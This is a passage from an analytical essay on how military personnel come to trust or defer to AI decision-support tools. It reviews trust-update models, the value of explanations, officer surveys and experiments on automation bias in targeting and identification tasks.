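*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives a simple model of how a sensible person might learn from experience. The model keeps one running total for successes and another for failures, and trust is the success total divided by the sum of both.

Suppose an analyst starts with 1 in both the success and failure totals, so that trust is 50 per cent, and adds 1 to the matching total after each result. After nine successes, the totals are 10 and 1, and trust is 91 per cent. A single failure then reduces it to 83 per cent, and it takes ten more successes to get back to 91. A failure should count for less when the analyst has seen more results, and a first failure after 98 successes would reduce trust only from 99 to 98 per cent.

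When Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who supervised simulated surveillance drones, though, a failure counted more than a success for most of them. In one of their illustrations it counts two and a half times as much. With that weighting, the detector's first failure after nine successes would reduce the analyst's trust from 91 to 74 per cent, and it would take 25 successes in a row to restore it. A detector whose flags are right 90 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent chance of getting its next 25 right. In the long run, the analyst's trust in it would settle at about 78 per cent.

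The 90 per cent threshold already accounts for a wrong strike being much worse than a missed target, so an analyst who also overweights failures counts that harm twice. If a detector's flags were right 95 per cent of the time, this analyst's trust would settle at 88 per cent, and the analyst would reject flags that clear the threshold.

Rare errors are hard to learn from, even for an analyst who weighs all the evidence correctly. Suppose that flags are right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary objects but only half the time on decoys, and that one flagged object in a hundred is a decoy. After 200 flags, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the analyst has not seen a decoy fool the detector. The analyst's running estimate of the detector's accuracy will probably be near 98 or 99 per cent, which is correct on average but gives almost no information about decoys. If the enemy then puts out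 decoys in large numbers, the estimate will be badly wrong, and the analyst will have had no warning.

In Lee and See's terms, this analyst's trust lacks specificity. Functional specificity means trusting each part of a system according to what that part can do, and temporal specificity means adjusting trust from moment to moment as conditions change. They treat specificity as distinct from calibration and resolution, and it may be the hardest of the three to achieve in software that combines many models. If a dozen detectors mark a map with the same yellow box, users may well think of them as one component. Distrust of the worst detector could then spread to the best, as Muir and Moray's finding suggests.

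The running estimate also needs feedback. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the person sees whether each task succeeded, and analysts often don't. Missed targets are especially hard to notice, because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. Decision support has an advantage over systems that act themselves. As Lee and See point out, operators can watch a program that cues possible targets without relying on it. A unit could therefore run such a detector alongside its existing methods for a month and check its flags against whatever the analysts establish by other means.

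### What an explanation has to do

Relying on a system the right amount isn't enough if one relies on it in the wrong cases. Suppose an analyst and a program disagree about 100 vehicles, and the program is right about 70 of them and the analyst about the other 30. An analyst who sides with the program in 70 cases picked at random will be right only about 58 times, while one who always sides with it will be right 70 times.

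Guo, Wu and colleagues call the loss from following a system too often or too rarely "reliance loss", and the loss from following it in the wrong cases "discrimination loss". Telling people how often the system is right can reduce reliance loss. To reduce discrimination loss, people need information that distinguishes one case from another, which an explanation might provide.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. For example, where 30 per cent of objects are targets, the detector produces 2,700 right flags and 350 wrong ones. If a missed target counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of 9, ignoring every flag gives a loss of 2,700 and striking every flagged object gives a loss of 3,150. With no other information, the commander should therefore hold fire.

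Suppose the software gives a reason for each flag. If analysts find the reason convincing for 80 per cent of the right flags and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, then 97 per cent of the flags with convincing reasons are right. Striking only on those flags reduces the cost to 1,170. But if the reasons are convincing for 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong flags, then 89 per cent of the flags with convincing reasons are right, the same as before. If these reasons persuade a commander to strike, the cost is 3,060, which is worse than getting no explanation and holding fire.

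An explanation therefore has to separate the cases in which the system is right from those in which it is wrong, and how well it must do so depends on the base rate and the threshold. Where 30 per cent of objects are targets, a convincing reason justifies a strike if reasons are convincing only about 1.2 times as often for right flags as for wrong ones. Where 2 per cent are targets, they must be convincing about 25 times as often. If the decision is only whether to send a drone, even the good explanation is useless in the 30 per cent case, because two-thirds of the flags with unconvincing reasons are right and the drone should go anyway.

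There is a strong argument against designing explanations to increase trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that an explanation may succeed by increasing distrust, if the system doesn't deserve trust. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model is correct.

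A faithful explanation of the model's reasoning isn't sufficient either. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can faithfully describe the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer. The description helps only if the reader can spot the mistake in it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its example is a program that determines whether a maze has a way out. If the program only answers "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the user can trace the route in seconds and catch any mistakes. Most explanations in the research literature show which features influenced the model, and Fok and Weld argue that these rarely allow such a check.

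A useful explanation saves analysts work by taking them to the evidence that would expose an error. Analysts need this help because they can't make full use of the data and the recommendation on their own, least of all with ten minutes to decide. Guo, Wu and colleagues essentially argue that an explanation derived from the data and the recommendation adds nothing for a perfectly rational user who already has both, so such a user wouldn't need the drawn route.

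A language model that links each claim in its summary to the original report lets an analyst check the claim by opening the report, but the links don't reveal reports that the model left out. A heat map showing that a detector responded to a vehicle's turret is less useful, because the turret may belong to a wooden decoy. The map could still expose an error if it showed that the detector had responded to the snow around the vehicle, and it may help engineers find faults before fielding.

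Users can verify very little of some recommendations. A planning aid can show that its route avoids known minefields and that the trucks have enough fuel, and a staff officer can check both. It can also give clear reasons for expecting the enemy to defend the bridge, but the officer can't check that forecast before the trucks have to leave.

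## Surveys: what officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from among these officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) presents their answers as the first experimental evidence of what shapes officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions.

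Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, with more than 800 ratings in total, according to an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The officers were a convenience sample, so the results may not hold for the US military as a whole.

### How the experiment worked

If a researcher asks officers whether military AI should be accurate, supervised and lawful, most will probably say yes to all three. In a conjoint experiment, people instead rate a whole package of features. A computer picks each feature at random, and the researcher then works out how much each one affected the ratings.

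Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Each officer read nine versions of the scenario and rated each from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). He then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. The versions differed in nine attributes:

| Attribute | What varied | Average trust |
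|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Purpose | Strikes, or non-lethal tasks such as intelligence and protection | 0.68 for intelligence, 0.66 for protection |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Control | Manual, shared between human and machine, or fully autonomous | 0.68 for shared, 0.59 for fully autonomous |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards | 0.47 at the highest level |
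| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | 0.58 at the lowest level |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | 0.67 for high |
| Regulation | None, US or international | 0.66 for US, 0.67 for international |
| Other users | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Each figure is an average over all the scenarios with that feature. Scenarios with maximum and moderate precision had, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and other features, so the difference of 0.11 between their averages is an effect of precision. On the original scale, this is a rise from about 3.4 to 3.8, or less than half a step.

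Lushenko also showed officers one scenario twice, before and after the other nine. Their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time, so the officers were evidently not answering at random.

### What moved the ratings

Civilian casualties had the largest effect on officers' trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest casualty level than at the lowest. That effect was nearly three times the effect of precision. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it by about the same amount. Officers trusted AI for intelligence 0.07 more than AI for strikes. They also trusted AI for protection 0.05 more than AI for strikes, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

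Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the technology carried out strikes.

Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, although only one average in the table is below the neutral point. The averages depend on which scenarios he included, so neither observation proves much. If he had left out the scenarios with very high civilian casualties, every other average would probably have been higher. The differences between features are therefore more informative than the averages themselves.

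### What the officers were rating

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the ratings seem to include a good deal of moral approval. An officer may give a low rating to a system that kills many civilians even while expecting it to perform reliably. Similarly, international regulation doesn't improve a system's sensors, though officers may reasonably assume that a regulated system has been tested more.

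The officers' comments support the same conclusion. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. In the decision rule, this is a judgment about how to weigh harms, and better test results would not change it.

Another officer wanted strike systems that operate without human control to have "precision above 95 percent accuracy". Accuracy and precision are different measures, though. Where targets are rare, most of the things that a system with about 95 percent accuracy identifies as targets could still be something else.

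The scenarios also stated the system's precision as a known fact. A real officer has at best a test report, perhaps from different terrain, and has to decide how far to believe it. The experiment shows that officers would trust a system more if they knew it was precise, which gives some support to the view that better engineering and testing will produce trust. But it doesn't show what evidence would convince officers that a system is precise. It also doesn't test DARPA's prediction that a lack of explanations will hold AI back, because explainability was not among the nine attributes.

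A bigger problem with applying the results to decision support is that nobody in the scenario receives advice from software. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario describes a new Army technology in a war that has already begun. He argues that senior officers probably judge AI by similar factors at every level of war, since their job is to connect battlefield operations to strategy. Yet he also cites research, including his own, in which service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. If they do, their answers about one are weak evidence about the other. He suggests that researchers who doubt the link write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, and that work should be done.

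### Supporting systems they do not trust

In a separate experiment at the same two colleges that month, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) asked officers about support as well as trust. He divided them at random into five groups. Four groups read about AI that worked at either the tactical or the strategic level, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read about a military AI technology without those details. All the officers rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

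The version closest to decision support was strategic AI under human oversight. Officers trusted it 10.5 per cent less than the baseline group trusted its unspecified technology, although the difference was significant in only one of Lushenko's two statistical tests. They trusted strategic AI under machine oversight 18.8 per cent less. Human oversight seems to have reduced officers' suspicion of strategic AI without removing it.

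The strangest result was that officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Their support was also about 6.5 per cent higher than the baseline group's support for the technology it was asked about. Lushenko calls this use of AI "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine directs the people.

This finding counts against the claim that distrust limits adoption. If officers will back adopting a system they do not trust, distrust need not stop the military from buying it. The finding also undermines Plummer's idea of judging a system's trustworthiness by whether people adopt it.

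Lushenko suspects that the officers felt obliged to go along with the Army's and Navy's plans for future war. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast discussion with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, he said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He may be right, but it can also be sensible to support a system one doesn't trust. An officer may want the Army to acquire it so that soldiers can test it and find its faults, or may think that even an unreliable system is better than being slower than the enemy.

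Distrust could still limit how much officers use the software after it is bought. An officer who supported buying a planning aid may ignore its plans, and a questionnaire rating of support would not show this. The gap between support and trust also mainly concerned machines that direct people, not software that advises them. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that distrust blocks procurement, but provides little evidence about whether distrust keeps officers from relying on software they already have.

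### Why an enemy's AI is a reason to adopt one's own

Lushenko's two experiments appear to give conflicting results on international competition. In the conjoint experiment, officers' trust hardly changed when the other user was China or Russia. In the five-group experiment, officers who thought the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were doing so tended to trust it more.

The conjoint result is better evidence of cause and effect, because Lushenko assigned the other user at random. In the five-group experiment he could only compare officers who already held different beliefs, so enthusiasm for AI might explain both their fear of falling behind and their trust. An enemy's use of AI is a good reason to want it too, but not evidence that one's own AI will work. One officer even saw Chinese adoption as a reason for caution, since China might also have developed ways to defeat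 the technology.

Officers in Finland, which borders Russia, make much the same case for adoption. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed students on the Finnish general staff officer course between 2023 and 2025. In total, 134 officers responded, 69 per cent of those invited, and most had served for ten to fifteen years. Asked whether the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring, many said such limits would weaken Finland's own forces. By autumn 2025, most respondents favoured using AI as widely as possible, reasoning that restraint would give the adversary an advantage.

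That was a marked shift from the earlier answers, but it may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because each course has different students.

### When Finnish officers would rely on AI

One of the Finnish questions is closer to decision support than anything in Lushenko's surveys. Turunen and Keinonen asked officers whether they could "directly rely on" an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared map of where everyone is and what is happening. They told the officers to assume that the law allowed it and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which was a sensible way to focus on the officers' own willingness.

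Many officers said they could rely on the picture if the system had been thoroughly tested and had proved reliable in practice, and if they understood how it worked. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single human, especially when combining large amounts of data, but still wanted a person to interpret the result. Others did not trust such a system yet but expected to in future.

These answers are largely consistent with well-calibrated trust. They also suggest that if a tested system remains unused, its owners should ask whether the officers have seen the test results. But the word "directly" makes the question hard to answer, because an officer who would use the picture after a colleague had checked it might agree or disagree.

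The officers were more divided about letting AI run narrow operations and give orders to soldiers. Many insisted that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. Some would allow AI to give an order when there was practically no alternative, and one suggestion was that it could command autonomous systems but not people.

Turunen and Keinonen conclude from their own survey and earlier American and Australian ones that officers trust a system more as they understand how it works. Lushenko's five-group experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since more educated officers trusted AI less. General education is different from understanding a particular system, but learning how software works can reveal reasons to distrust it.

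### Cadets and the British study

In November 2023 Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. He reports for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

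Accepting a less accurate system can be reasonable if missing a target would do more harm to the mission, because the decision rule then requires a lower chance of being right to justify acting. The cadets' choice is therefore not necessarily youthful recklessness. It is less reasonable if they underestimated the harm of hitting the wrong target, which they may have done, since few of them are likely to have had to answer for a strike. The survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of rank and experience.

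*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, questions the common assumption that young people who grew up with computers will automatically trust AI in war. Lushenko said on the podcast that cadets could be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be, and that being used to it doesn't mean they understand it. A training course that raised cadets' trust without teaching them when the system fails would create this problem.

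Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, studied human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond its normal limits. They held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and accountability. Lushenko cites the study as showing that senior British officers judge military AI by factors similar to those in his own survey. Some of the principles matter for AI too, but opinions about enhancing soldiers are weak evidence of whether officers would believe a target recommendation.

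### What a questionnaire cannot capture

Lushenko's conjoint results appeared in January 2026, but the officers answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to supply their models for American defence work (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, “war”*). An officer who read "AI-enabled military technology" in 2023 may well have pictured a drone, but might now think of a language model that summarises intelligence reports, and could trust it more or less than the drone. The ratings are therefore a poor estimate of how much officers trust AI today, although the preference for precise systems over imprecise ones has probably lasted.

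Lushenko acknowledges that his survey also did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Officers read that a system would cause a certain number of casualties, and a wrong rating had no consequences. His article for the Modern War Institute describes an earlier survey by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, in which troops responsible for coordinating drones with ground forces preferred crewed aircraft when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed this result, but it suggests that an officer's general opinion of a machine may be a poor predictor of what the officer will want when lives are at risk.

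Stated trust can mislead, because people can rely too much on an aid they underrate, as Skitka's students did. If officers behave the same way, those who say they distrust their software could still be relying on it too much, and a campaign to win their trust would make the problem worse. Researchers can check for this by giving the same people both a questionnaire and a task in which some of the advice is wrong, as they have with cadets at West Point.

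## Experiments on whether people follow the machine's advice

The West Point cadets' aircraft-identification task came from an earlier experiment on the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail.

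People practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then had ten real rounds, each with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, a team member gave them a recommendation and they could change their answer. A computer chose at random whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether the recommendation was right.

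People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how persuasive the advice was. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted a person's first answer only about half the time, however good they were at the task. Assuming nobody abandoned an answer the advice supported, people switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

### A little knowledge of AI

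Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. When the adviser was an AI, people with the lowest scores switched answers in 20 per cent of rounds. The rate was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest.

They explain this curve with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, novices are wary of AI, people who know a little are too impressed by it, and people who know a lot can tell when to check it.

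The average respondent was close to the peak of the curve. If the explanation is right, a short briefing could make wary officers rely on AI more without making them better at judging it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, so the curve doesn't show how taking a course would affect someone.

Some switches correct a mistake and others create one, so the switching rate is a poor measure of automation bias. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. People who know more about AI therefore seem to choose better when to follow the machine's advice, but few respondents knew much about it. Only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions right.

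Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, which may discourage planners who hope that testing will create trust. The description had an effect mainly on people whose general trust in AI was already above the median. People also preferred a tested human to a tested AI, but they preferred an AI still in testing to a human still in training.

Respondents got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got none right switched their answers in more than 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as tested, so some of the apparent automation bias in this experiment may have been reasonable.

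### The same task at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the task in May 2025, with 702 people from the public sample who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The study measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which enough of the aircraft was visible for people to check the advice, and counted only the rounds in which an AI gave that advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 per cent. The civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent.

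These percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates for rounds with wrong advice alone, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap.

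Even the adjusted rates may understate the difference between the cadets and the civilians. A person who has made the same mistake as the AI has no right answer to give up, and the civilians made more mistakes. During practice, the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon roughly 10 per cent of their right answers and the civilians roughly 35 per cent.

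Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

This conclusion probably results from how the rounds were counted. The paper describes them as rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but there are too many for that to be true. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The count covers 516, nearly all of them, so it must include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

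About 258 of the 516 rounds would have had correct advice, and the paper classes 229 of them as rejections. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of these 258 rounds. That is hardly possible for people who scored 77 per cent in practice on a choice between two options. Most likely, the paper counts everyone who kept their answer as rejecting the advice, including those whose answer was already correct. If so, the 44 and 45 per cent figures are a very poor measure of aversion in either group.

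The result on automation bias is sounder, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain it, but accept that they cannot prove this. Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation, because someone who can see that an aircraft is friendly doesn't need the machine's advice. They adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, since a person who guesses has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.

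The groups also differed in other ways, as the civilians came from nine countries and took the task in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft were the same and the average person's understanding of AI has hardly changed. That is a bold assumption because chatbots became widespread in those years, especially as Horowitz and Kahn themselves theorise that a little experience of AI changes how much people rely on it. An experiment that trained half of each group and then gave civilians and cadets the task in the same month could separate these explanations.

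The cadets also answered questions about their attitudes. Their average score for trust in AI was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the civilians' 0.59, yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. Across the two groups, the trust score did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets' response was reasonable, but an adviser can be tested extensively and still do badly. In the experiment, both kinds of adviser were wrong half the time. Officers who respond to evidence of testing also need to ask for the results, or a supplier could win their trust by describing how much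 testing it did.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) studied a task closer to deciding whether to bomb a building than aircraft identification is. They built a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. In two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, they compared how people responded to target intelligence from the system and from human intelligence officers.

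Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than from the machine. The difference was largest where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this was a single study with clear limitations.

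Comparing how often people follow human and machine advice cannot rule out automation bias. Suppose people approved 80 per cent of strikes on human advice and 70 per cent on the machine's, but only half of the targets were genuine. They would trust the machine less than the humans and still rely on it far too much. To detect this over-reliance, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and measure how often people approve them.

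The result also does not have to mean that people were averse to algorithms, because a small, constant doubt about the machine could produce a difference that appears only in the most dangerous cases. Suppose an officer thinks that a target has a 93 per cent chance of being genuine if human analysts found it, and an 88 per cent chance if the machine did. With few civilians nearby, the officer might require only an 80 per cent chance to approve a strike, and would approve both. If heavy civilian harm were expected, the threshold might rise to 90 per cent, and the officer would approve only the target the analysts found. Whether the officer's doubt about the machine is a bias depends on how accurate the machine and the analysts are.

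More detailed information removed the difference between the two sources of advice. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. Shandler and colleagues call such additions "explainable AI" features and report that they also led people to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully.

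This is some of the best evidence for DARPA's prediction that people will not use machines that cannot explain their output. The details seem to have been evidence about the target rather than an account of how the model worked, so people could assess them for themselves. In the example above, they might raise the officer's estimate for the machine's target from 88 per cent to more than 90.

Approving more strikes is an improvement only if the extra ones are right. The difference between approval rates for the machine's targets and the humans' can disappear because people approve more of the former or fewer of the latter. An experiment that varied both the details and the accuracy of the targets would show whether the explanations helped people choose or merely reassured them.

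Approval rates also depend on more than trust. The same reader's summary links vengefulness towards the enemy, being male and conservative politics to approving more strikes. Someone who wants revenge may approve a machine's target without trusting the machine.

The findings contrast with press reports, which Shandler and colleagues mention, that Israeli operators approved some of the Lavender system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Both could be accurate. A participant who knows researchers are watching may be more careful than an operator with hundreds of names to get through, and a commander's instructions can make an operator approve a target they would otherwise question.

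### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in people without military training. Participants had to identify enemy combatants and civilians in ambiguous images and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion, which disagreed with theirs at random.

Participants often reversed both their identification and their decision to kill when the machine disagreed. Its disagreement was random and so carried no information, which means that anyone whose initial judgments were better than chance would on average become less accurate by deferring to it.

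The robot's appearance made little difference. People trusted a robot in the room no more than the same robot on a screen, and they trusted the most human-like virtual robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. People therefore cannot be deferring mainly because the robot has a friendly face, and they could well defer to a plain box on a map too.

People with a robot adviser may not notice that they defer to it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, collected people's comments after they received moral advice from a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser said they had followed it blindly, but few people would describe themselves that way. Those who sided with the robot gave their own reasons, and their comments can't show whether they would have thought of those reasons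 without it.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no detectable effect of AI advice. The researchers tested 81 trainee officers, with funding from the Australian Army. Each trainee played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. The trainees watched 12 video clips of a stranger approaching, each about 20 seconds long, and could click a mouse to shoot. Their orders were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

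In one series of clips the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those a computer-vision system would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw, but the trainees often misjudged it. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, which is standard for this kind of analysis, trainees who watched the higher-resolution clips decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when he held a camera. They would then have shot most of the people with cameras. An accurate label could have corrected many of these mistakes, but apparently it didn't help.

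The study was small enough to miss a useful effect. By the same calculation, correct labels could have raised the 29 per cent to about 38 per cent without the increase being statistically significant. In the other series, the trainees averaged about 95 per cent correct, so there were few mistakes for the labels to prevent.

Dobos and colleagues also told the trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. An experiment on civilians gives some reason to doubt that a warning has such a large effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. In the first phase, participants misclassified 32 per cent of those patterns if they had been warned, 35 per cent if they hadn't, and 4 per cent if they had no AI.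 The warning seems to have helped more in the second phase, when the error rates were 15 per cent with it and 24 per cent without.

### Why the results differ

The five military experiments gave people different kinds of decision as well as different kinds of advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Answered before seeing the advice? | Could check the advice? | Response to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
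| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Yes | In the easier rounds | Most switching among people with some AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Yes | In the easier rounds | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
| Shandler and colleagues | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | No | Only with the added details | Approved fewer strikes than on human advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | People without military training | Yes | With difficulty | Often reversed their decisions |
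| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | No | Yes, on the video | No detectable effect |

None of the five experiments compared people who answered before seeing the machine's answer with people who didn't, so they can't show how much answering first helps. It should protect people, since it gives them a judgment of their own to compare with the machine's. But Holbrook's participants answered first and still often gave up their own answers, and the Australian trainees ignored the labels without having answered first.

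Whether people could check the advice explains more of the pattern. The Australian trainees could see the stranger's hands, and the cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide. Both groups mostly kept to what they saw. Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain image, and they deferred to the machine. Horowitz and Kahn found the same tendency within one experiment, where people switched answers on an AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the result doesn't show which of the two made people switch more often.

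A study of radiologists suggests that expertise only partly makes up for a lack of conclusive evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Although the radiologists were doing their own job, wrong advice misled them far more often than it misled the cadets. The cadets could check an aircraft's wing tip against the guide, whereas a mammogram can support more than one reading.

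The Israeli personnel held back from following the machine's advice even though they could check very little in the first experiment. Refusing was the cautious option for them because a strike on the wrong building cannot be undone. In the aircraft task, answering "friendly" or "enemy" had no consequences. An officer might therefore accept a machine's identification of a vehicle as a tank and still refuse to bomb it on that basis alone. In air defence, officers might be more willing to follow the machine, because doing nothing may let a missile through and following the advice can look like the cautious choice.

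None of the participants faced the consequences of a real decision. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey, regardless of how many aircraft they got wrong. In real operations, fear of killing someone might make operators check more carefully, or make them glad to let a machine share the blame.

Participants also couldn't choose whether to have an adviser. An officer in a headquarters may be able to leave a program closed and plan by hand, which is what planners worry about when they say that distrust blocks adoption. The Israeli result partly supports them, because it shows that doubts about a machine can change what people do with its recommendations. It doesn't show how many officers would stop using the system, or whether they would start again if it gave them more detail.

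### Advice from a system that is usually right

In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong half the time. No army would knowingly field a system that unreliable, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. In service, operators are more likely to use a system that is nearly always right, and its rare errors may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

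The radiologists' experiment imitated this. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists therefore had some experience on which to base their trust, while the cadets had only a sentence about testing. This may be another reason why wrong advice misled the radiologists so much more often.

The cadets also could not make errors of omission in the aircraft task, because they never had to notice something the adviser failed to mention. An analyst who watches a map for hours may stop searching the parts where the software has drawn no boxes. That habit takes time to form, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey. Their resistance to an adviser that was wrong every other time is weak evidence of how they would treat a detector that had been right for two months.

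## Experiments on explanations and confidence displays

A display that gives reasons for its recommendations can make people accept more of them. To find out whether it also helps people decide which ones to accept, researchers have to measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

### Why an aid errs, and how often

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids.

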